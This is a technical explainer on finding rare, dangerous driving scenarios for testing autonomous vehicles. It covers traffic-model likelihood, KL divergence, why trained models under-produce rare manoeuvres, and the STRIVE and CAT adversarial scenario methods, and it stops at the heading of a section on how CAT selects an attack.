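# Finding rare driving scenarios for testing autonomous vehicles: likelihood, plausibility and coverage

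## Driving scenarios, traffic models and likelihood

Developers train and test the software that drives autonomous vehicles partly in simulation, where a computer moves virtual cars, cyclists and pedestrians around the vehicle and crashes injure no one. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), manufacturers must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

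Recordings of everyday driving contain few of the situations that matter most for safety. Researchers therefore build traffic models from those recordings and push the models towards dangerous behaviour. If they push too hard, the simulated cars leave the road or turn more sharply than any car can. In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) call this a recurring tension, because a search that aims only at collisions can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism requirements can make the attacks less effective.

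### What a scenario contains

A scene is a static snapshot of a traffic situation, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) credits the standard definitions to Ulbrich and colleagues. A simulated scenario consists of a road layout, the starting positions of all road users and their movements over several seconds. Each road user's movement is a trajectory, a sequence of positions and headings at regular intervals. At a common rate of ten samples a second, an eight-second trajectory has 80 points.

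Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail. A functional scenario is written in ordinary language, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the test vehicle". A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, for instance a gap of 5 to 30 metres, and where possible a probability distribution over them. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, and is the only kind the simulator can run.

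The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose driving system is being tested or trained. An adversary is a simulated road user whose behaviour the tester chooses in order to make the ego vehicle fail. It need not look hostile, and can be a car that merges a little too close. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) calls a scenario safety-critical if the ego vehicle causes or nearly causes a collision, or needs an extreme manoeuvre to avoid one.

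Two datasets and one simulator recur in this research.

- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds more than 100,000 recordings of 20 seconds each from six US cities, over 570 hours in all, as Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021).
- Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues' *nuScenes* (2019) is a smaller collection of 1,000 scenes, also 20 seconds long, with data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging).
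- MetaDrive, which Li, Peng and colleagues introduced in *MetaDrive* (2021), is a lightweight open-source simulator that can import recorded maps and traffic.

### Replay, reactive traffic and closed loop

The simplest way to move the surrounding traffic is to replay a log, so that every other car repeats the path a real car took when the log was recorded. Replay is as realistic as simulation gets while the ego vehicle does what the recording vehicle did. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier or changes lane, the other cars still follow their recorded paths, even if they hit it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public competition for traffic models, points out that replay therefore heavily overestimates how aggressive real drivers are.

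Reactive traffic responds to the ego vehicle. It can follow a fixed rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes a car speed up or brake according to its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two. Montali and colleagues find such rule-based cars too accommodating. Learned models, which pick each road user's next move from patterns in recorded driving, are meant to react without being too accommodating.

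In a closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. At each step the driving system observes the scene and chooses the ego vehicle's next move, the simulator moves everyone else, and the new scene becomes the input for the following step. An open-loop simulation computes the whole future at once, so nothing that happens along the way can change it. Traffic in a closed-loop simulation need not react to the ego vehicle. It can be replayed, since the ego vehicle's choices still change its own position and what it sees. An adversary can also be replayed. In *CAT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) choose the attacking car's entire trajectory first and then play it back while the ego vehicle drives.

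The choice of traffic model strongly affects test results. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, built 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording. When they replayed the other vehicles unchanged, at least one collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of the scenarios. The researchers had picked departures that would create a conflict, so this figure does not estimate how often replay fails in general.

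Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AETHER*, running four driving systems through the same 656 episodes with replayed and then with reactive traffic. Under replay, 195 episodes contained a collision that was not the ego vehicle's fault, nearly always because a replayed car ran into it from behind. With reactive traffic, the number fell to 9. Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 113 to 139, but the change was not statistically significant. Replay therefore added many crashes that revealed little about the driving systems. The experiment did not test whether the reactive cars drove as real people do.

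### Time to collision

A common measure of danger is time to collision: the seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. For one car following another, *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) gives it as

time to collision = gap between the cars ÷ (speed of the follower − speed of the leader)

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. If a car moves in 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle while driving 5 metres per second slower, the time to collision is 2 seconds. If it enters the same gap at the ego vehicle's speed, the formula gives no finite value, although the ego vehicle would have very little room if the car then braked. More generally, for any two paths, time to collision is the time until the predicted positions first meet, or infinity if they never do.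 The value therefore depends on how the motion is predicted, and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) warns that for most prediction models the measure is much less valid at intersections. A low value shows that a scenario is critical, but it is not evidence that a real driver would have caused it.

### Priors and log-likelihood

A traffic situation can continue in many ways, so a useful traffic model has to output more than one forecast. Let X be the model's input, which consists of the map and the movements of all road users so far, and let Y be a possible future trajectory of one of them. A prior is a model trained on recorded driving that gives P(Y|X), the probability distribution of Y given X. For example, *MotionLM* (2023) describes the prediction task for the Waymo dataset, in which a model must supply six trajectories for each target road user, each with its likelihood.

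This example uses invented numbers. A car is driving in the lane next to the ego vehicle, slightly ahead of it. A prior allows four continuations.

| What the neighbouring car does | Probability | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Merges normally | 0.09 | −2.41 |
| Cuts in tightly | 0.0099 | −4.62 |
| Swerves across at an almost impossible angle | 0.0001 | −9.21 |

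Testers want to find the tight cut-in, which is rare and dangerous but which real drivers do perform. They want to avoid the swerve, which is just as dangerous but which practically no driver would or could perform, so a crash there reveals almost nothing about safety on the road. Random draws from this prior would produce the cut-in about once in 100 attempts and the swerve once in 10,000. A search that looks only for crashes ignores this difference in likelihood and may well settle on the swerve, because it leaves the ego vehicle less chance to escape.

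The last column holds the log-likelihood, log P(Y|X), here with natural logarithms. A certain outcome would have a log-likelihood of zero, and less probable outcomes have more negative values. Equal differences correspond to equal ratios: the cut-in and the swerve lie 4.6 apart, which means that the cut-in is 99 times as probable. Logarithms are also convenient for trajectories, because a model that builds a trajectory step by step multiplies many small probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

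log P(Y|X) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, X)

Here yₜ is the position and heading at step t. Longer trajectories tend to have lower total log-likelihoods, so comparisons are meaningful only between trajectories of the same length. Because positions are continuous, many priors give a probability density rather than a probability. A density can exceed 1, so its logarithm can be positive, and its value depends on the unit of measurement. A log-likelihood of −5 from one model may therefore mean something quite different from −5 from another.

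Researchers use the same quantity to judge the priors themselves. They take N recorded scenarios that the model has not seen and compute the average negative log-likelihood of what the road users really did:

−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(Yᵢ|Xᵢ)

A lower score means the model assigned higher probability to real behaviour. Montali and colleagues rank traffic models by an approximation to this score. The full future of a scene has too many dimensions to score directly, so they use a smaller set of summary measures.

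Likelihood is different from plausibility, which is whether a real road user could behave this way. In the table, a cut-off at 0.001 would keep the cut-in and remove the swerve, but only because the invented numbers leave a gap between them. With a trained prior, nobody knows in advance where to set the cut-off. A very low value can mean either that a manoeuvre is physically absurd or that the recordings contain few examples of it.

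### KL divergence

Log-likelihood scores one trajectory at a time. To create rare scenarios, researchers often change the whole distribution, replacing the prior P with an adversarial distribution Q that gives more weight to dangerous behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(Y|X) · log [Q(Y|X) / P(Y|X)]

The sum runs over all trajectories Y. It is the average, over trajectories drawn from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each trajectory's probability under Q to its probability under P. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if Q gives positive probability to a trajectory that has zero probability under P. Swapping Q and P generally changes the result.

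Suppose an adversary makes the neighbouring car stay in its lane half the time and cut in tightly the other half. The divergence from the prior in the table is 1.67. If the adversary replaces the cut-ins with swerves, the divergence rises to 3.96, so a limit between the two values would rule out only the second adversary. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents a training system called ADV-0, formulates its adversary's task with a limit of this kind.

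However, such a limit constrains the average shift, so small shares of bad behaviour can be added without exceeding it. If one percentage point of probability in the original prior moves from staying in lane to the swerve, the swerve becomes 101 times as frequent, but the divergence is only 0.037.

### Three uses of rare scenarios

Developers use rare scenarios to find failures, to train a driving policy (the function that turns what the vehicle observes into steering and braking) and to estimate a crash rate. A set of scenarios that suits one purpose can mislead when used for another. Suppose the ego vehicle avoids a crash when the neighbouring vehicle stays in lane or merges normally, but crashes in both the tight cut-in and the swerve.

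Finding failures is the least demanding use. Each scenario only has to be possible, however rare, because engineers can examine the few results and discard the absurd ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two versions of this task. Falsification looks for any behaviour of the surroundings that makes the system break a safety requirement, and here it could return either crash. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model, and would return the cut-in.

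In training, the policy adapts to whatever traffic is simulated, so the whole mixture has to be believable. Zhang and colleagues envisage millions of training episodes for CAT, too many for anyone to inspect individually. If the swerve happened half the time, the policy might learn never to drive beside another car. Zhang and colleagues require adversarial traffic to stay in line with realistic traffic, since the policy would otherwise be of no use in practice. The frequencies need not match those on the road, because the purpose is to over-represent tight cut-ins.

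Estimating a crash rate requires correct frequencies as well as possible behaviour, because every scenario contributes to the result in proportion to its probability:

P(crash|X) = Σ P(Y|X) · 1[the ego vehicle crashes in Y]

The last factor is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. In the example, the sum is 0.0099 + 0.0001 = 0.01, or one crash in 100 such encounters. If real drivers cut in tightly only 0.2% of the time, the true figure is 0.0021 and the estimate is nearly five times too high, even though every simulated cut-in looked realistic. A tester who samples dangerous behaviour more often than it naturally occurs must also multiply each result by an importance weight, the ratio of its natural probability to its probability under the tester's sampling.

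The recordings can distort the frequencies even before any adversary is involved. Ettinger and colleagues assembled the Waymo dataset by searching a far larger body of driving for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters. The dataset is therefore rich in interactions, but a prior trained on it may well overstate how often they happen on the road.

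## Why trained models mostly produce ordinary driving

Developers train most traffic models by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model's parameters to lower the average negative log-likelihood (defined in the previous section) of the training recordings. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual first stage of training for traffic simulators, known as behaviour cloning. Every recording has the same weight, so a tight cut-in that occurs once in 100,000 recordings supplies one of the 100,000 terms in the average. It therefore contributes roughly 1/100,000 of the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters. Its term can be larger than the others while the model predicts the manoeuvre badly, but the other 99,999 terms move the parameters towards predicting ordinary driving.

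Perfect training would not change this. Suppose the recordings show N drivers in the same situation, and nₖ of them choose behaviour k. If the model gives that behaviour probability pₖ, the loss is −Σₖ (nₖ/N) log pₖ, which is smallest when pₖ = nₖ/N. The best possible model therefore gives each behaviour a probability equal to its share of the recordings, so it produces the cut-in once in 100,000 draws.

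### Correct and excess concentration

A trained model should produce mostly ordinary driving, because that is how people mostly drive. But some models make rare behaviour even rarer than it really is, which is an error. For example, a model might give a probability of one in a million to something drivers do once in 100,000 times.

If the model gives the cut-in its true probability, testers can compensate for its rarity by sampling it more often and multiplying each result by its importance weight. The same procedure gives a wrong answer if the model concentrates too heavily on ordinary driving and underestimates the cut-in's probability, because the weight is calculated from that estimate. In the example, the cut-in would contribute only a tenth of what it should to the estimated crash rate, however many simulations the tester ran.

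Underestimating the probability of a rare cut-in barely changes the training loss. If a model predicts the cut-in at 1 in a million when the true figure is 1 in 100,000, and raises all other probabilities in proportion, the average loss increases by 0.000014. Predicting ordinary merges at 8% when the true figure is 9% would increase the loss by nearly 47 times as much.

Excess concentration is also hard to detect because nobody knows the true probabilities. Each traffic situation happens once, so the recording contains only one future. Hwang and colleagues point out that the Waymo competition's realism score compares simulations with that one future, so it cannot distinguish a model that merely fits it from one that captures the range of plausible behaviour.

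LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem for text in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. They trained a language model on 1.5 million sentences and used it to generate an artificial language, so they knew the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on another 500,000. The new models underestimated the probability of these sentences, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. The models overestimated the probability of ill-formed sentences, not common ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

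Many traffic models predict motion step by step, much as language models predict text, so they may make a similar error, though the experiment did not involve traffic. If the result also holds for traffic, a model may give too little probability to tight cut-ins and too much to impossible swerves, which would make likelihood a poorer guide to plausibility.

### How few examples the recordings contain

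*WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of unusual situations, illustrates how rare such situations are. An automated search found that 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving, met the criteria for long-tail scenarios, and human reviewers then cut the share to 0.03%. The largest groups involve intersections, debris on the road and pedestrians, so near-collisions presumably make up an even smaller share of the driving.

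Crashes are even rarer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, use a rate of about two crashes per million miles for human drivers. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers reports from 2014 to 2017, gives the same rate for conventional cars, one crash per 500,000 miles. Both figures are research benchmarks, not official statistics. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the 570 hours of driving in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset cover about 17,000 miles. At the benchmark rate, the recording vehicle would have about a 3% chance of crashing even once over that distance.

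The same arithmetic applies to simulation. If an event has probability p in each independent sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A one-in-a-million event therefore needs about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The same chance of seeing a crash at the human benchmark rate requires 1.5 million miles of driving, or about 22 million eight-second scenarios at 30 miles per hour.

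Measuring how often the event happens takes many more samples. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) shows that plain random simulation needs roughly 1/(pε²) samples to estimate the event's probability p with a relative error of ε. For a one-in-a-million event and an error of 10%, that is 100 million samples.

### The curse of rarity

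*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) analyses how an event's rarity affects learning. Deep learning estimates each gradient from a batch of examples. If a batch holds 10,000 examples and the event has a probability of one in a million, 99% of batches don't contain the event, and those batches update the model's parameters using only ordinary driving.

Ordinary examples also add noise. Liu and Feng divide the data into normal events, A, and rare events, B, and assume that the normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Each normal example still pushes the parameters in some random direction, and these pushes cancel out only over very large batches. Setting them to zero would leave the expected gradient unchanged and make the estimate much steadier:

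variance with all events ≥ 10ʳ × variance with only B contributing, where r = −log₁₀ P(B)

For a one-in-a-million event, r is 6, so the ordinary examples raise the variance at least a million-fold. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential in r, which means the variance rises in inverse proportion to the event's probability.

The size of the factor depends on a further assumption, that squared gradients are on average as large for normal events as for rare ones. Liu and Feng argue that this roughly holds at the start of training, when the parameters are still random. But in a traffic model that learns from recordings, ordinary driving supplies most of the useful gradient at that stage. The average gradient from ordinary driving approaches zero only after the model has learned to predict it. The two assumptions therefore fit different stages of training, so the theorem is better evidence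 for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Driving data is too unbalanced for the standard remedies. According to Liu and Feng, the imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks is often more than a million to one, while existing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. The difficulty grows as driving systems improve, because safer systems produce fewer failures to learn from. An earlier version of their paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), adds that crashes alone would make a poor training set for a driving policy. The policy also needs near misses, in which the vehicle avoided the crash, so that training can compare success with failure.

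### Repeating the dangerous recordings

A developer could show the model its few dangerous recordings more often. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* that doing this too much easily leads to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but performs poorly on new ones. Their team at Waabi, an autonomous vehicle developer, extracted about 500 dangerous clips from the company's driving logs and held back a fifth for evaluation, which left about 400 for training.

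Suppose a developer mixed 400 such clips with 10,000 ordinary ones and drew a dangerous clip half the time. Each dangerous clip would appear 25 times as often as each ordinary one. The model would train repeatedly on the same 400 combinations of road, speed and gap, and could lower its loss by memorising them without learning how a cut-in changes when the gap is shorter or the road bends. LeBrun and colleagues observed a similar problem in their language experiment. After about five passes through the data, one model gave the training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities but still underestimated the probabilities of sentences it had not seen.

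Gong and colleagues first trained a general traffic model on ordinary and dangerous driving. They then trained a second component to steer that model towards dangerous driving, and tested several mixtures of real and simulated dangerous clips as its training data. They counted a near miss when the ego vehicle's time to collision with the vehicle ahead fell below 3 seconds.

| Share of real clips in the dangerous training data | Scenarios with a near miss |
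|---|---|
| 0% | 39.5% |
| 40% | 58.3% |
| 60% | 58.3% |
| 100% | 35.4% |

The result is consistent with 400 clips being too few, but the evaluation set was small and the experiment did not separate overfitting from other effects of scarce data. When Gong and colleagues trained a standard model only on dangerous scenarios, near misses rose from 22.9% to 31.2%, but the error in reproducing recorded trajectories grew by 28%. They attribute the larger error to the loss of ordinary examples, which help a model learn how background traffic moves. Unlike repeating existing clips, adding new crash recordings would make the training data more varied.

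### Distributions with thin tails

A model's mathematical form can make it produce too little rare behaviour, even when data are plentiful. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from the United States, Europe and China to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. Modellers commonly assume that the real acceleration follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, around the predicted mean, so that deviations of more than five standard deviations have a probability of about 6 in 10 million. On average across the datasets, such deviations were about 71,000 times as frequent as that.

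That figure probably overstates the effect of the bell curve alone. Compared with a standard Gaussian, it implies that about 4% of observations lay beyond five standard deviations, which is the most that any distribution allows if the standard deviations are right. So the network's standard deviations were probably too small in some datasets.

The consequences for simulation were large. Chen and colleagues used the network to drive simulated motorway traffic, starting from German recordings. With Gaussian deviations, the traffic covered 35.3 million miles without a crash, where the human benchmark would predict about 70. They then replaced the Gaussian with a distribution whose tail falls much more slowly:

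P(deviation larger than σ) = (1 + |σ|/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0

With this distribution, called a shifted power law, the simulation produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, not significantly different from the benchmark of 2. The result is unusually direct evidence of excess concentration because it comes from comparing a model fitted to recordings with an outside measure of crash frequency. It is weaker evidence that the simulated crashes were realistic, because the simulator draws a new random deviation at every step, whereas a distracted driver makes the same mistake for seconds at a time.

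*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that simulators also underproduce rare scenarios because they almost always vary physical conditions independently. Suppose that a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1% of drives. Independent draws would combine all three once in a million drives. On real roads, heavy rain makes the surface slippery and reduces visibility at the same time, so all three occur together more often.

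### Losses that reward the closest prediction

If a model outputs a single trajectory and is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is the average of what drivers do. When nine drivers in ten stay in their lane and the tenth moves 3.5 metres across, the best prediction is a shift of 0.35 metres, which none of them made.

Many forecasting models instead output a fixed number of trajectories, each with a probability, and developers train them with a winner-take-all loss. For each recording, this loss updates only the trajectory closest to what happened. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that it works much like K-means, a clustering method that assigns every data point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points. The loss produces more varied trajectories than ordinary likelihood training,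 under which these models often collapse until all their trajectories are nearly identical.

The probabilities can be hard to interpret because a common intention, such as turning right, can be split into many similar trajectories, each with a small probability. A trajectory with a low probability may therefore be a rare manoeuvre or just one version of a common one.

These models typically start with 64 trajectories and keep five or six, so a later search of the final set cannot find any behaviour that the set omits. Wu and colleagues tested Wayformer, a forecasting model, on nuScenes and kept the five trajectories with the highest probabilities. On average, the closest of the five ended 8.29 metres from the vehicle's real position. Merging similar trajectories into five groups instead reduced the error to 3.05 metres without retraining. This shows that the probabilities are unreliable,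 but the experiment measured ordinary accuracy, not how far the probabilities understate rare behaviour.

### Sampling and fine-tuning

Developers can also remove rare behaviour when they run a trained model. Many models build trajectories from a fixed vocabulary of short movements. Under top-k sampling, the simulator chooses each movement from only the k most probable ones. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) compares values of k of 5, 32 and 64.

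Lowering the sampling temperature, T, has a similar but more gradual effect. The simulator raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. This temperature is separate from the one that adversarial methods use to favour harmful candidates. For the four continuations in the previous section's table, T = 0.5 reduces the frequency of the tight cut-in from about 1 in 100 draws to 1 in 8,300. Top-k sampling with k = 2 eliminates it.

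Fine-tuning a model for realism can narrow its range of behaviour further. Hwang and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between repeated simulations of the same scene. SMART, a widely used traffic model, scored 0.1655. Four methods of fine-tuning SMART each improved its realism score but reduced its variety by between 4% and 14%. In one scene, SMART gave almost all its probability to driving straight on, while a version of Hwang and colleagues' own model also produced occasional U-turns. This suggests that SMART gave too much probability to driving straight on, but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows how many drivers would have turned there. Greater variety can also come from unrealistic motion. The model with the highest variety in the study, 0.2046, allowed cars to slide sideways.

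One cause is the direction in which some fine-tuning methods measure KL divergence. Let P be the distribution of real driving and Q the model. Maximum likelihood corresponds to minimising KL(P ‖ Q), which becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to something drivers do. These fine-tuning methods use the reverse, KL(Q ‖ P), which averages over what the model produces, so omitting a rare behaviour increases it only slightly. Removing the tight cut-in from the earlier table and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1 gives a reverse divergence of only 0.01.

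When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned their own model with the reverse divergence, its variety fell from 0.1858 to 0.1684. They then flattened the target distribution slightly by raising its probabilities to the power 0.99, which brought variety back to 0.1828. This flattening raises the odds of a one-in-a-million manoeuvre, relative to a near-certain one, by only about 15%.

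## STRIVE and CAT: searching within a fixed traffic model

A traffic model that mostly produces ordinary driving still assigns some probability to dangerous manoeuvres. STRIVE and CAT search a trained model for those manoeuvres without changing it. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE to find a driving system's weaknesses. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues designed CAT to supply adversaries while a driving system is being trained, which requires a much faster search. Both methods are based on the idea that an attack drawn from a model of real driving should remain plausible.

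### STRIVE's latent space

STRIVE's traffic model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which describes each possible future with a short list of numbers called a latent vector. It has three main parts, all neural networks:

- The encoder turns a recorded future into latent vectors.
- The prior network receives only the map and the past movements, and outputs a probability distribution over latent vectors.
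- The decoder turns latent vectors back into trajectories.

Each road user has its own vector of 32 numbers, and the prior network gives each number a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The numbers have no assigned meaning, but a small change in them might make a car brake slightly earlier or drift towards the next lane.

At each half-second step, the decoder predicts every vehicle's acceleration and change in turning rate. A kinematic bicycle model, a simplified set of equations for how a wheeled vehicle moves, converts these into the next position. This keeps the motion physically reasonable even when the latent vector is unlikely.

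Training minimises the squared distance between decoded and recorded trajectories, with added penalties for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. It also minimises the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's, which trains the prior network to give high probability to latent vectors that describe real futures. The likelihood of a latent vector z, p(z|X), can later serve as a measure of plausibility, but it differs from the likelihood of the trajectory, P(Y|X).

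### How STRIVE searches for a crash

STRIVE starts its search from a recorded scene. It keeps the first 2 seconds, encodes the following 6 seconds as latent vectors and adjusts those vectors in 200 steps of gradient descent. Gradient descent requires calculating how a small change in one car's path affects the ego vehicle, but many driving systems are black boxes that don't provide this information. STRIVE therefore includes a stand-in for the ego vehicle in the traffic model. At every step, it runs the real driving system and adjusts the stand-in to match. By the end of the search, the stand-in was off by an average of 1.23 metres for a driving system that reacts to traffic.

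The other vehicles' latent vectors change to minimise a sum of four terms:

L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

The first term, the adversarial collision loss, pulls vehicles towards the ego vehicle:

L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ · ‖yᵢₜ − ŷₜ‖²

Here yᵢₜ is the position of vehicle i at step t, and ŷₜ is the position of the stand-in. The weights δᵢₜ are proportional to exp(−distance) and sum to 1. If one car comes within 2 metres of the ego vehicle at some moment, another comes within 5 metres, and all other distances are large, the first car has a weight of 0.95 and the second 0.05. The search therefore concentrates on the first car, and nobody has to choose the adversary in advance.

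The second term rewards likelihood under the prior:

L_prior = −(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ log p(zᵢ|X)

The weight wᵢ is close to 1 for vehicles far from the ego vehicle but falls towards 0.005 for the likely adversary (Rempe and colleagues, appendix). Moving one of a vehicle's 32 numbers three standard deviations from its mean lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5. Before the division by N, this adds 4.5 to the loss for a distant vehicle but only about 0.02 for an adversary at the minimum weight. Rempe and colleagues loosened the term because the training data contain no collisions, and they found it difficult to make a vehicle hit the ego vehicle under a strong penalty. The prior therefore constrains bystanders far more than the adversary, whose plausibility depends largely on the decoder and the other penalties.

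L_init keeps the latent vectors close to those of the recorded scene, again with a lower weight for the adversary. L_coll penalises non-ego vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the drivable area. STRIVE also excludes cars behind the ego vehicle from the attack, to avoid uninformative rear-end crashes.

Because the search can change the motion of all vehicles at once, they sometimes cause a crash together without being programmed to cooperate. On the project's website, Rempe and colleagues show cases in which one car obstructs the ego vehicle, which brakes hard and is then hit by another car.

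### Checking whether the crash was avoidable

If several cars box in the ego vehicle, even perfect driving cannot prevent a crash. STRIVE therefore runs a second optimisation, which keeps the other vehicles on their adversarial trajectories and searches for a likely ego trajectory that avoids all collisions. The search covers 8 seconds instead of 6, so the solution does not end just before another crash. If it finds no solution, STRIVE discards the scenario.

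This check can accept a scenario that no real driver could have handled, because the optimisation has access to the whole future. In one example from Rempe and colleagues, the solution was to stay out of a roundabout before the attack was apparent.

The check can also reject avoidable crashes. Rempe and colleagues tried many settings of a rule-based driving system on the generated scenarios. On average, 29.8% of the settings avoided the crash when STRIVE had found a solution, compared with 11.8% when it had not. The check therefore removes harder scenarios, but the second figure would be zero if all of those crashes were unavoidable. SaFeR, a later system, makes avoidability a formal constraint.

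### STRIVE's results on nuScenes

Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 eight-second sequences from nuScenes and kept just under 500 in which a collision seemed feasible. They attacked two kinds of ego vehicle. One replayed its recorded path, and the other used a rule-based driving system that reacted to traffic but could not change lanes.

| Ego vehicle | Scenarios with a collision after the search | Collisions with a solution |
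|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 43.7% | 82.4% |
| Rule-based | 27.4% | 86.8% |

Without the search, the rule-based system collided in 1.2% of the same scenarios. The search made collisions more than 20 times as frequent, but it still failed to cause one in nearly three-quarters of the scenarios. After the solution check, the 1,200 sequences yielded about 118 usable crashes.

Rempe and colleagues tested whether the traffic model improved plausibility by comparing STRIVE with a method that used only the bicycle model, collision penalties and a preference for gentle acceleration. The comparison covered 139 scenarios in which both methods caused a crash with a replayed ego vehicle.

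| Measure | Without the traffic model | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Adversary leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the nearest recorded ego trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Negative log-likelihood of the adversary's latent vector | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Crashes with a solution | 73.4% | 83.5% |

The first three rows are better evidence of plausibility than the likelihood comparison because they do not depend on STRIVE's model. That comparison favours STRIVE, since the same model generated STRIVE's attacks and scored both methods.

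A further experiment gives another reason to distrust likelihood as a measure of plausibility. In attacks on the rule-based system, the bystanders' average negative log-likelihood was 365.2 with all four loss terms, but only 6.8 when Rempe and colleagues removed L_init, the term that keeps bystanders close to their recorded behaviour. This suggests that the model assigned much lower likelihood to vectors fitted to real driving than to those found without L_init.

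The experiment also suggests that the prior may not have needed so much loosening. With L_init removed, Rempe and colleagues gave the adversary the same prior weight as the bystanders. The adversary's negative log-likelihood fell from 611.6 to 110.4, while the collision rate fell only from 34.6% to 30.5%. The share of crashes with a solution also fell, from 80.1% to 76.1%, so the stricter prior did not make the remaining crashes easier to avoid.

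The generated crashes showed that the rule-based system could not change lanes, and Rempe and colleagues also used them to tune its settings. Adding the crashes to the tuning data reduced the collision rate in new adversarial scenarios from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary driving from 4.6% to 6.0%. With a second group of settings, which a learned classifier activated in dangerous situations, the collision rate was 4.6% in ordinary driving and 54.3% in adversarial scenarios.

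### CAT's factorisation

STRIVE took 6 to 7 minutes to attack the rule-based system in a scene with ten vehicles. That is fast enough for building a test set but too slow for training, where the driving policy keeps changing and needs new adversaries. Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a choice from a short list.

Let A be the adversary's future trajectory and E the ego vehicle's. CAT looks for the A that is most probable given that a crash happens. By Bayes' theorem,

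P(E, A | crash, X) = P(crash | E, A, X) · P(E, A | X) / P(crash | X)

The denominator is the same for every pair of trajectories, so it does not affect the choice. The chain rule of probability splits the joint forecast into two parts:

P(E, A | X) = P(A | X) · P(E | A, X)

Whether two vehicles collide depends only on their trajectories, so X drops out of the crash term. Summing over the ego vehicle's possible trajectories gives the quantity to maximise:

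P(A | X) · Σ_E P(E | A, X) · P(crash | E, A)

The three factors are the prior probability of the adversary's trajectory, the ego vehicle's probable response and the chance that the two trajectories collide. An existing motion predictor can supply the first factor, so CAT needs no new traffic model.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle reacts to the adversary but not the reverse. The chain rule holds without this assumption, but in practice the assumption justifies choosing the adversary's whole trajectory before the ego vehicle moves. The adversary therefore cannot adjust its attack or brake to avoid a crash in response to what the ego vehicle does.

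CAT also assumes that causing a crash is equivalent to minimising the ego vehicle's return, the total reward it collects in an episode. The proof assumes that the policy always drives towards its destination and that any collision ends the episode. In the simulator CAT uses, however, the default penalty is 1 for hitting a vehicle and 10 for leaving the road. An adversary could therefore reduce the return more by forcing the ego vehicle off the road than by hitting it, but CAT would give forcing it off the road a score of zero.

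### How CAT selects an attack

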